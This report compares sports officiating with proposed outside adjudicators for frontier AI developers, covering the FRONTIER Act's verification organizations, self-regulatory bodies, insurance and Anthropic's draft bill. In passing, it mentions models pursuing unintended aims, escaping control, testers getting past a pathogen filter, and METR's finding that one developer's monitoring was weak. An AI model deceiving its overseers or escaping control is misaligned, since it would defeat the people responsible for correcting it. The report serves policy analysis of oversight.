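# What sports officiating teaches about designing independent adjudicators for AI developers

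## What officials do in sport, and what an adjudicator of AI developers would do

Sports officials are the referees, umpires and judges who rule on a contest while it is under way. They decide whether a ball landed in, whether a tackle was a foul, or what score a dive deserves. People outside the competing teams have done this work in organised sport for more than a century. Sports organisations have also set up boards to write the rules, panels to assess officials' decisions, investigators to look for bribery, and tribunals to hear complaints. They keep good records, so economists and lawyers have been able to study how well the arrangement works.

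Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, still do much of their own safety assessment. Several 2026 proposals would give part of that work to an adjudicator, an outside person or body that rules on whether a developer has met a standard. Its designers have to decide who pays it, who picks it and who checks its work. Sports bodies answered those questions long ago, sometimes badly, and the results are on record.

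### One penalty, five jobs

Early in England's 2026/27 Premier League season, Nottingham Forest were drawing 1–1 at Liverpool when the Liverpool goalkeeper, Alisson, collided with Forest's Williams. The referee gave Forest a penalty, a shot from twelve yards with only the goalkeeper to beat. Forest scored, Liverpool equalised in the 82nd minute and the match ended 2–2, as Anfield Index's *Liverpool penalty decision declared wrong by authorities* recounts.

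The rule behind the penalty came from the International Football Association Board (IFAB), which writes the Laws of the Game used worldwide. The associations of England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have one vote each on the board, and FIFA, the world federation, has four. Changing a law takes a three-quarters majority, or six of the eight votes, so FIFA needs the support of at least two British associations, and the four associations together still need FIFA's. Changes also have to wait for an annual meeting, so nobody can redefine a foul during a dispute about one.

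A single referee makes the decisions on the pitch. Under *Law 5* (2026), the chapter on referees in the laws published by England's Football Association (FA), those decisions rest on "the opinion of the referee" and are final on the facts of play, including the result. A video assistant referee (VAR), an official who watches replays, checks every penalty but may step in only for a "clear and obvious error". In this match the VAR did not intervene, and once Forest had taken the kick, no review could undo the decision. The officials came from Pro Ref, which runs professional refereeing in England. Its managers pick a team for each match after ruling out anyone with a declared tie to either club.

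A panel of five graded the decisions afterwards, with no effect on the score. The Premier League explains that the panel has three former players or coaches, one representative of the league and one of Pro Ref, who watch clips of the major incidents and vote on each. According to the published verdicts (Premier League, 2026), the panel voted three to two that the penalty was wrong, because the contact followed inevitably from Alisson's momentum and fell short of a foul. It also voted five to none that the VAR was right not to intervene. These verdicts are consistent because the referee had to be right, while the VAR had only to spot an obvious mistake.

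The FA's integrity team, rather than that panel, checks whether anyone took money. The FA's *Essential Information for Media 2026-27* (2026) describes how the team monitors betting markets on English football and works with bookmakers and the Gambling Commission on suspicious patterns. The FA has a separate procedure for players who fool a referee. If a former official, a former manager and a former player each review the footage and all agree there is a case, the player faces a charge and a two-match ban.

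Liverpool could not appeal the penalty. If the referee had sent Alisson off, the club could have asked a Regulatory Commission, a three-member FA tribunal, to lift the suspension, but it would have had to prove an "obvious error". A club tried this for the player Aden Baldwin in March 2026 and failed, with no further right of appeal (FA, 2026). The Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears disputes from many sports, also does not interfere with officials' decisions on the field unless someone shows bad faith, bias, corruption or something similar (National Law Review, *What is the Field of Play Doctrine?*).

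Different people do the five jobs, but the same organisations are involved in several of them. The FA votes on the rules, helps to fund Pro Ref, investigates corruption and houses the tribunal. The Premier League also helps to fund Pro Ref, has a seat on the grading panel and agrees with Pro Ref which incidents the panel sees. Dividing the work stops any one person from marking their own decisions, but it does not by itself make anyone independent.

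### The same jobs when a company releases an AI model

In a hypothetical case, a developer announces that its new model is safe to release because a filter blocks any request for help making a dangerous pathogen. An outside body tests the model, gets past the filter in 9 of 20 attempts, and disputes the developer's claim.

| Job | The penalty at Liverpool | The disputed AI release |
|---|---|---|
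| Writing the rules | The IFAB | Whoever decides how often a filter may fail: a legislature, a standards body or the developer |
| Ruling | The referee, with a VAR | The outside body, if its "no" binds the developer |
| Grading the rulings | The panel of five | Someone who checks later whether the body judged well |
| Investigating corruption | The FA's integrity team | Someone who asks whether the body's staff were hoping for jobs at the developer, or whether the developer sent a different model for testing |
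| Hearing appeals | Nobody | A court or tribunal open to the developer, and perhaps to people whom the model puts at risk |

The top row differs most from football because a developer may well have written the standard for its own release, whereas no club writes the Laws of the Game. If the developer's policy allows failure in up to half of attempts, 9 failures in 20 is a pass, and the outside body has no rule to enforce.

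Meta, the owner of Facebook, has already split the jobs in roughly this way. *Private Supreme Courts* (Fontana and Schleicher) describes its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove posts. The Board has guaranteed funding and must give written reasons, and its members have years of job security. Meta has promised to obey the Board in most circumstances, but the Board applies Meta's own rules.

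The job of ruling also has two parts, and in AI different bodies may do them. An auditor establishes and reports facts about a developer, and an adjudicator decides what follows from them. For example, an auditor might find that a filter failed in 9 of 20 attempts, and an adjudicator might then rule that this is too many and the release must wait. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for work that checks a company's specific claims and also assesses its systems and practices against relevant standards, with access to non-public information. Under that definition, an auditor may conclude that a company falls short of a standard and still have no power to stop anything. One body can hold both roles, as a referee usually does, but football sometimes separates them. In the same round of matches, a VAR established that a foul on an Arsenal player had happened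 just outside the penalty area, and a penalty became a free kick.

The two halves can fail separately. If the panel's majority is right, the Liverpool referee misjudged contact that every camera had recorded. An AI adjudicator could have the opposite problem, ruling sensibly on findings that the developer had shaped.

### Four parts of independence

Most people take independence to mean that an adjudicator isn't paid by the parties it judges. According to the Premier League, the competitions fund Pro Ref, so no club pays the referee of its own match, although clubs own the league that helps to pay. There is less financial separation in AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) observe in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that in most third-party audits of algorithms, the company under audit pays the auditor.

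The second part is independence from the parties' power to appoint or dismiss adjudicators. Even if a body has secure funding, its members can fear the parties they judge if those parties choose who sits on it. Liverpool cannot pick or sack a referee. A developer that hires its own evaluator can look for a lenient one, which Brundage and colleagues want to prevent with standard terms of engagement.

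Social pressure is the third, and it can work without money or a contract. In a stadium it comes from the crowd and from players who surround the referee, and the FA can punish a club whose players do this. For an AI adjudicator, it would probably come from former colleagues at the company, journalists following the launch, and politicians with views on whether a delay would do the country too much harm.

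The last part, independence from the parties' control of evidence, hardly comes up in football because broadcast cameras film every match and neither team can withhold the pictures. In AI it may be the hardest part to achieve, because the developer usually holds the model, the logs and the computers the model runs on. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who designed twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and access to models. Evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources were at most partially independent. The paper also examines a 2025 test of AI agents by several governments' safety institutes. Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, and its staff are among the report's authors, but there is no sign in the record that it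 ran any of the models.

A high mark on one part does not make up for a low mark on another. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this rule to audits of AI agents. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls and pays the auditor (*P*), how far the auditor's AI tools share components with the system under test (*S*), and who could have altered the evidence (*E*). The overall grade is the lowest of the three, *g* = min(*P*, *S*, *E*). If a government appoints and pays an auditor that uses no AI tools, the audit earns a 3 on the first two scales. But if the auditor works from logs that the developer could have edited, the audit gets a 1 for evidence and a 1 overall. The scheme leaves out social pressure, which is hard to grade from documents.

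Their *S* scale has no close parallel in refereeing, but it will matter if adjudicators use AI for checking, because reviewers built on the same model tend to miss the same faults. If *n* reviewers' misses have a correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to only *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent reviewers. At ρ = 0.5, even a thousand reviewers are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

Capture is the process by which a judging or regulating body comes to serve those it judges. It can happen without a bribe. For example, an evaluator that expects to need the developer's cooperation next year may soften this year's report without being asked. A body has legitimacy when those affected by its decisions accept its right to make them, even when it decides against them. Independence should help a body gain legitimacy, and Fontana and Schleicher argue that applying rules announced in advance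 and explaining each decision also help. But a captured body can keep its legitimacy for years if those affected don't know it has been captured.

### Why sport is useful evidence

Sport produces many similar decisions. The panel received 27 incidents from the nine matches in the round that included the Liverpool penalty. At that rate, it would receive about a thousand in a season, all governed by the same Laws. Researchers also have the footage, the scores and the officials' names, all of which are public.

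The panel later judged 21 of the 27 decisions right and six wrong, two of which the VAR had already corrected. The value of this check depends on the question. The panel voted unanimously on all six incidents that depended on a position, such as whether a player was offside. Its four split votes all concerned fouls or handball, where the "correct" answer is the opinion of a majority of five people. Findings about officials' errors are firmest in sports and decisions where an instrument can settle the matter.

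Sports keep changing their rules, and some changes work as natural experiments, separating cases almost as a trial would even though they weren't made for research. When the pandemic shut spectators out of stadiums in 2020, the same referees went on ruling on the same teams without a crowd. Few changes isolate a single cause so well. From 2026/27 the Premier League publishes the panel's verdicts every week. It had previously kept the full judgments private, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Premier League To Share Independent Body's Review of Referee, VAR Decisions*. Simply comparing the years before and after wouldn't show whether publicity makes referees more accurate, because Pro Ref merged its groups of elite referees for the same season.

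Others have used sport to think about rule enforcement elsewhere. Meg Jones and Karen Levy, who study law and technology, compared how American football, baseball, tennis and golf adopted automated officiating, because people turned out to have much clearer views on that than on police cameras or courtroom software. Popular Science's *Before trying robot judges, let's learn from robot referees* reports that fans do not quite want perfect enforcement, since bad calls are part of the drama. That is a reason to be careful about borrowing from sport, because nobody wants such drama in a ruling on a dangerous AI model.

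### Where the comparison can fail

Sports officiating and the adjudication of AI developers differ in four ways that could invalidate the comparison, and every mechanism below, from appointment to appeals, has to account for all four.

An adjudicator of AI developers would make few decisions, so its accuracy would be hard to measure. Telling an official who errs 10% of the time from one who errs 20% of the time takes about 200 decisions from each, at the usual levels of statistical significance and power. Football officials make enough decisions for this, but a body that ruled on 20 releases a year would need a decade, by which time the models, the staff and probably the rules would have changed. Many of its rulings could never be checked, because nobody finds out whether a blocked model would have done harm.

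Much of the evidence before an adjudicator of AI developers would be secret, whereas anyone can rewatch the Alisson collision and decide whether they agree with the two panellists or the three. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details of a developer's safety and security work are legitimately confidential, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes AI firms as reluctant to give even auditors access to their models. Outsiders would often have to take a ruling on trust, which makes it harder to see when the adjudicator has made an error or been captured.

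In AI, experts also dispute the standards themselves, both which tests measure danger and how much danger is acceptable. Football's panellists disagreed about whether one contact met a threshold, but they were all applying the same Laws. Without an agreed text for AI, it is hard to say what would count as an adjudicator's error, which makes a method that grades officials by their errors hard to apply.

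An adjudicator of AI developers would also have no opposing team to object when it wrongly favours a developer. When Forest appeal for a penalty against Liverpool, a wrong decision either way hurts one of the teams, which has a motive to object and a good view of the incident. A developer will object to a wrong "no", but a wrong "yes" hurts people who may not know about the ruling and who, as Brundage and colleagues point out, have little ability to scrutinise or contest what developers do. Rival developers might complain on their behalf, but they have upcoming releases of their own and may prefer a lenient adjudicator. Without some substitute for the opposing team, nearly all the complaints the adjudicator receives will push it towards leniency.

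## Current proposals for outside judgment of AI developers

Most outside review of frontier developers in the United States is still voluntary. The proposals of 2026 would make review compulsory, or at least give developers a reason to seek it. They differ on who sets the standard, who picks the adjudicator, who pays it, what it may see, what it can order, and who can remove it.

### What outside review looks like now

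In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had claimed that as of July its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Such a finding will soon be out of date, since the next model will probably be more capable.

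METR was much less satisfied with the report's argument than with its conclusion. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers who have only the public version can't check METR's interpretation of those examples.

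METR was acting as an auditor, since it had no power to hold back a model or order better monitoring. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much such a review can establish. The levels run from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. A single review of one part of a developer's own report would presumably rank low. Brundage's organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), promotes more demanding audits.

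Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access much like an employee's. He also wants legislation to include them. Legislation would matter because a company can withdraw access that it grants voluntarily.

Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier models, through S.B. 315, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). The essay *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* criticizes New York's equivalent law for leaving outside assessment almost entirely to the developer's discretion. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, provides for a voluntary federal framework for reviewing models before release.

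### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

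Duties increase with the size of the developer, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | A public report on each new model; a report to government on any critical safety incident within 72 hours |
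| Large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | A published framework for managing catastrophic risk; an annual compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

A developer has to pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds to enter a higher tier. A company that spent $30 billion on AI in three years and earned $4 billion would not need an IVO, however dangerous its models were. This could matter for a well-funded laboratory that keeps its best models for internal use and sells little. The bill lets the government raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

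A large developer must hire a third party each year for a compliance audit, which checks whether the developer has followed its own published framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the results. The auditor gets access to staff, systems and unredacted records, but the developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence" but no licence. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

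An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body, licensed by government, that assesses how a developer manages risk. Its job is harder than the compliance auditor's because it must judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate, as well as whether the developer has kept its commitments. It weighs a model's anticipated benefits against its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both, to determine whether the benefits are greater.

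Congress would leave most of the detail to the IVOs. Each applicant for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would decide whether they are adequate. Two licensed IVOs could therefore measure the same developer differently, as long as both met any minimum requirements the Under Secretary sets.

The developer in the earlier example, whose pathogen filter failed in 9 of 20 attempts, would face both kinds of review if it were in the top tier. If its framework tolerated that failure rate, the compliance auditor would report that it had complied, unless federal minimum requirements ruled out such a lax limit. The IVO would have to judge whether the model's benefits were worth the chance that someone would get past the filter and make a weapon. More testing would help the IVO estimate that chance, but it would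 also need to estimate the model's value to everyone who uses it.

An IVO chooses how often to report but must do so at least once every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer has no formal opportunity to negotiate the wording before the government sees it. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it is doing about any recommendations, and the IVO has seven more days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must issue a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time, including to reproduce a result, and the proposal seems to allow a different IVO to do it.

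**An IVO can recommend corrective actions but cannot order them.** Section 5 of the bill penalises a developer for refusing access or failing to respond, but not for leaving a recommendation undone. The Under Secretary's regulations are supposed to cover when corrective action becomes mandatory, so the force of a recommendation would depend largely on them. A release also does not have to wait for an IVO's approval, so the developer with the leaky filter could go ahead while the IVO was still writing its report.

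If an IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, and may also do so without a referral. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and renewal requires a new finding. Violating an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation can bring up to ten years in prison. In this report's terms, the IVO is an auditor that gives opinions, and the Secretary is the adjudicator, but only for emergencies. If an IVO finds that the precautions are inadequate but the danger is not imminent, no one is clearly responsible for stopping the developer.

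Both the government and the developer can remove an IVO, in different ways. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if, among other grounds, it loses its independence from the industry, departs materially from its approved plan, or uses methods that technology has made obsolete. An IVO also loses its licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives an IVO a good reason to put its concerns in writing.

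The developer, however, hires the IVO, and section 5 has no rule on when it may dismiss one. Section 5 also sets no limit on how long an IVO may serve the same developer and no cooling-off period before an IVO's staff can take jobs there. By comparison, US law since 2002 has required the lead partner on a listed company's financial audit to step aside after five years. The section on compliance audits bars payment tied to results, but section 5 does not repeat that bar for IVOs. The bill tells the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding transparency, which may or may not fill these gaps.

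A lenient IVO would face little legal risk. The bill makes it immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, unless someone proves by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The main penalty for poor judgement is therefore loss of the licence, which depends on someone discovering that the IVO judged poorly.

The bill partly makes up for AI's lack of an opposing team. State attorneys general can opt in to receive the reports, challenge redactions that look too broad, and sue a developer that breaks its duties. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident in confidence, but they would see only the redacted assessments, and the bill exempts the government's copies from freedom-of-information requests. METR's experience with Anthropic suggests that redacted passages can be the ones that would change a reader's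 mind.

Even if licensing took no time, compulsory reports might not start until two years after the bill became law. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and existing very large developers then have until a year after the first available IVO gets its licence. The first report could take another six months.

### The case for competing verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea behind IVOs under the name "regulatory markets". Governments would set safety outcomes and license private regulators, and AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a version he compares to bank supervision, and Fathom, a non-profit, has turned it into model legislation. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the legal research institute LawAI, describes these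 proposals and criticizes the idea.

Proponents of private verifiers point out that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that rules fixed in advance go out of date as the technology changes. They argue that private verifiers would be closer to the technology and that competition would push them to find better and cheaper tests. The government would only have to check whether the verifiers delivered the outcomes it had asked for.

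The effect of competition among verifiers depends on what they compete over. A developer choosing among licensed IVOs will want one that is quick, cheap and discreet, and may also want one that finds few problems. If the government can recognise a lax IVO and revoke its licence, competition should stay mostly on speed and quality. But the argument for private verifiers assumes that the government understands AI poorly, and a government that cannot judge developers may also have trouble judging verifiers. Proponents can reply that checking a verifier's record is easier than testing a model. That is probably true in fields where failures are frequent, but catastrophes are too rare to provide much of a record.

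Fathom has become cautious about competition between verifiers for catastrophic risks. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, it favours compulsory verification for these risks and a voluntary system for ordinary harms to people and property. It says a competitive marketplace fits the voluntary tier "more naturally than the mandatory one", and it leaves open whether there should be one IVO or many. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would use a competitive market in the mandatory tier.

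Supporters of the bill also appeal to other industries. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) points out that Boeing does not decide alone whether a plane is ready to fly, that drug companies do not approve their own trials, and that public companies do not sign off on their own accounts. These examples support outside judgment in general, but a public agency makes the final decision on planes and drugs, while a company pays a private firm to audit its accounts. An IVO would be much more like the auditing firm.

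States have tried milder versions, in which certification is voluntary and brings a legal benefit. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have shielded developers from tort liability (the duty to pay for harm they cause) if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session. Connecticut enacted a pilot in the spring that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates will help a company in court without giving it full protection. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the model. A voluntary scheme is weak evidence of how an IVO would behave under the FRONTIER Act, because a developer that expects to fail can stay out.

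The LawAI essay objects that developers would typically both select and pay the organisations that certify them, so an IVO with high standards might be acting against its own financial interest. Sport provides good evidence on what happens when one side pays the judge. The objection may be stronger while assessors are few and poorly funded. An article in Tech Policy Press on funding independent assessment describes many of them as small and at risk of depending directly on AI companies for money. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules in June 2026. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiques the blueprint provision by provision and finds that the assessor institutions it relies on mostly still have to be built.

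A shortage of assessors could give an IVO some protection, because a developer with only two assessors to choose from cannot shop around for long. But an IVO with only one or two possible clients can hardly afford to lose any. Congress seems to have anticipated this problem, since the FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative arm, to report every year on the size of the IVO market and how independent IVOs are from the industry.

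### Ways to take the choice away from the developer

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, has proposed a clearinghouse that would assign auditors to developers. A developer would have no more say over its auditor than a football club has over its referee. This is the smallest change to the IVO model that would meet the objection that developers select their own auditors. The standards and the auditors' powers would still have to be settled separately.

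A more ambitious proposal would create a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces rules for an industry under a government supervisor. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have both backed such a body for AI. Mark Thomas argues for one in Lawfare and notes that part of the infrastructure already exists. Every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates risk management among its members. Thomas wants a statute to give the Forum the legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight it lacks.

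A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) would resemble English refereeing quite closely in pay and selection, since brokers jointly fund FINRA, an existing SRO, and cannot pick their own examiner. Its weakness is that the industry would draft the rules, which the government would then approve or change. An SRO could also come to serve its members, a danger that sport's governing bodies illustrate. In July 2026 the White House was considering an independent body modelled on FINRA, according to Tech Policy Press (2026), but the executive order on it has stalled.

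Amodei has preferred a public agency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), including the power to block or reverse releases that fail high safety standards. Anthropic published a legislative framework at the same time. As The Decoder describes it, qualified third parties would have to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency would then decide whether to block or withdraw a model.

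This design separates the auditor from the adjudicator most clearly, and it gives the final decision to someone whose income does not depend on the developer. The agency would still need people who understand the models, and most of them work for developers. Its independence from politicians would be less certain, given the dispute in *Trump v. Slaughter* over the president's power to dismiss the heads of such agencies.

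The LawAI essay instead proposes compulsory liability insurance. A developer would have to buy cover for the harm its models might do, and the insurer would assess the risk. The developer would still pay its assessor, as it would with an IVO, but an insurer that was too lenient would charge too little and eventually lose money paying for the damage, without anyone having to prove misconduct.

That incentive works best for losses that are frequent enough to price and small enough to pay. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, describes insurers moving to exclude AI risks and a lack of the data on the frequency and severity of losses needed to price them. It suggests a federal backstop for catastrophic losses too large for the private market, similar to the one for nuclear accidents. A backstop would make cover easier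 to sell, but it would also weaken the reason for using insurers, since taxpayers would bear part of the losses that the insurer was supposed to worry about. Even without a backstop, an insurer that can go bankrupt has less reason to worry about losses larger than it can pay.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, but it differed considerably from Amodei's FAA model on who decides. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Politico report, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill* (2026). Evaluators would have to tell the department about an imminent risk within 72 hours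 of completing an assessment. These provisions are close to those of the FRONTIER Act, and the payment rule is clearer than the one for IVOs.

However, the evaluators would not need a licence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that they could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that the evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The same objection applies to IVOs, but their main safeguard, the risk of losing a licence, would be absent here.

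The draft would also make it harder to stop a model. The government could block one only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers* (2026). These thresholds resemble the FRONTIER Act's, but the procedure differs. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary's order takes effect before a court reviews it, and a court may overturn a final order only if it is unlawful or arbitrary. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator. Hashim adds that the court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the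 public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not mention the harm of leaving the model available.

Involving a court would protect developers from an administration with a grudge, and Hashim attributes the draft to Anthropic's experience as the target of a "capricious executive branch". But a court that has to start afresh on a technical dispute would be slow to deal with an imminent danger. Hashim also considers the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state law, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

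The table compares the draft with both reviews in the FRONTIER Act and with an SRO that copied FINRA's arrangements.

| Question | FRONTIER Act: compliance auditor | FRONTIER Act: IVO | FINRA-style SRO | Anthropic's draft: evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The developer, subject to federal minimum requirements | Congress in outline, the IVO in detail with federal approval | The industry body, with federal approval | No federal standard for a safe model |
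| Who picks it? | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Nobody has a choice, as there is one body | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer, but not by result | The developer, with details left to regulation | Member companies jointly | The developer, but not by result |
| What does it see? | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Whatever its rules require members to show | The developer and its models, at intervals |
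| What can it order? | Nothing | Nothing, but it must refer imminent risks | Penalties for members | Nothing, but it must report imminent risks |
| Who can remove it? | The developer | The developer by contract, the government by licence | The federal supervisor | The developer, with no licence to revoke |

Giving the same power to a different body would not solve every problem in the table, because even a fully independent adjudicator would have to rely on the evaluations available. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), warns that it remains very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that there is little agreement about the key risks.

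### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

None of the federal bills is law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described legislation on 30 November as largely stalled. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, and their leaders have called for a law on AI, but they would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, expects the threat of a veto to favour a light-touch bill.

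The federal agency, the clearinghouse and compulsory insurance are still only proposals, and Anthropic's bill is a draft awaiting revision. In his essay of 30 November, which he calls an early outline, Amodei goes further than that draft in some respects by proposing embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development. Of the IVO schemes, only Connecticut's voluntary pilot has become law.

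A federal law could also remove some of the outside review that states already require. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists the Illinois audit law among the state laws the FRONTIER Act is meant to override, and Anthropic's draft would override it too. The FRONTIER Act would replace the Illinois audits with federal ones and let the Under Secretary tighten the rules as models changed, while Anthropic's draft would leave any tightening to Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI argued that a law overriding the states should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

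## How crowds and other audiences sway officials

The current bills contain detailed rules on payment and licensing but few on social pressure. In football, such pressure seems to cause much of home bias, officials' tendency to favour the home team more than play justifies. Researchers have studied it by playing crowd noise to referees in a laboratory, measuring stoppage time, and comparing full stadiums with empty ones. They still disagree about how much of the bias comes from the crowd and how much from the club that hosts the referee.

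### A foul that could go either way

Suppose a referee with one angle and a second or two to decide can't tell whether a tackling defender reached the ball first. Thousands of people shout for a foul if a home player went down, but most of the stadium stays quiet if a visitor did. If the shouting makes a foul seem even slightly more likely, the referee will penalize the visitors' doubtful tackles more often than the home team's. This can happen without a bribe, and the referee may sincerely believe every decision. Noise should matter little when a foul is obvious, so most of the bias will come from doubtful cases.

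There are two explanations for why crowd noise sways referees. Unkelbach and Memmert, in *Crowd noise as a cue in referee decisions*, propose that referees use it as evidence. Crowds tend to shout when there has been a foul, so a referee who listens will often be right, but a partisan crowd shouts mainly about fouls by the opposing team. The other explanation is that referees want to avoid disapproval. They know how the crowd will react to a decision against the home team, so in doubtful cases they avoid the stress by not giving one.

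The remedy depends on how the crowd sways the official. An official misled by noise needs quiet while deciding, but quiet won't help one who fears the disapproval of angry people waiting outside.

*The influence of crowd noise and experience upon refereeing decisions in football* (Nevill, Balmer and Williams, 2002) tested the effect of noise on 40 qualified referees from a club in North Staffordshire. They all watched the same 47 challenges from a Premier League match between Liverpool, the home team, and Leicester City. After each challenge, the tape stopped for six seconds before showing the match referee's decision, while the referees marked their own. The researchers randomly assigned 22 referees to hear the crowd and 18 to watch in silence.

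| Average number of challenges, out of 47 | With crowd noise | In silence |
|---|---|---|
| Foul by the home team | 12.5 | 14.8 |
| Foul by the away team | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| No foul | 17.2 | 19.2 |
| Uncertain | 7.4 | 3.7 |

Referees who heard the crowd gave 15.5% fewer fouls against Liverpool than those who didn't, while the small difference in fouls against Leicester could easily be due to chance. They were also uncertain twice as often. In a real match, an uncertain referee lets play continue, which helps the team that committed the foul.

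Nevill and colleagues found no sign that experience protected referees from the noise, although a sample of 40 could have missed a modest effect. The result for home fouls was barely statistically significant, and all the challenges came from one match. But both groups judged identical play, which is impossible in a study of real matches. The experiment also gives some support to the idea that referees treat noise as evidence, since no crowd could boo a referee who was watching a screen. The researchers still think avoidance may have played a part, because the sound of an angry crowd alone could make a referee anxious about a bad call.

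### Added time

Avoidance better explains what happens at the end of a match. After 90 minutes the referee adds time for injuries, substitutions and other stoppages. Chicago Booth's *Are You Blind, Ref?* explains that many referees don't track how long play has stopped, and the rules leave the amount of added time to their discretion. Referees can learn from the shouting what the home supporters want, but not how much time the match has lost.

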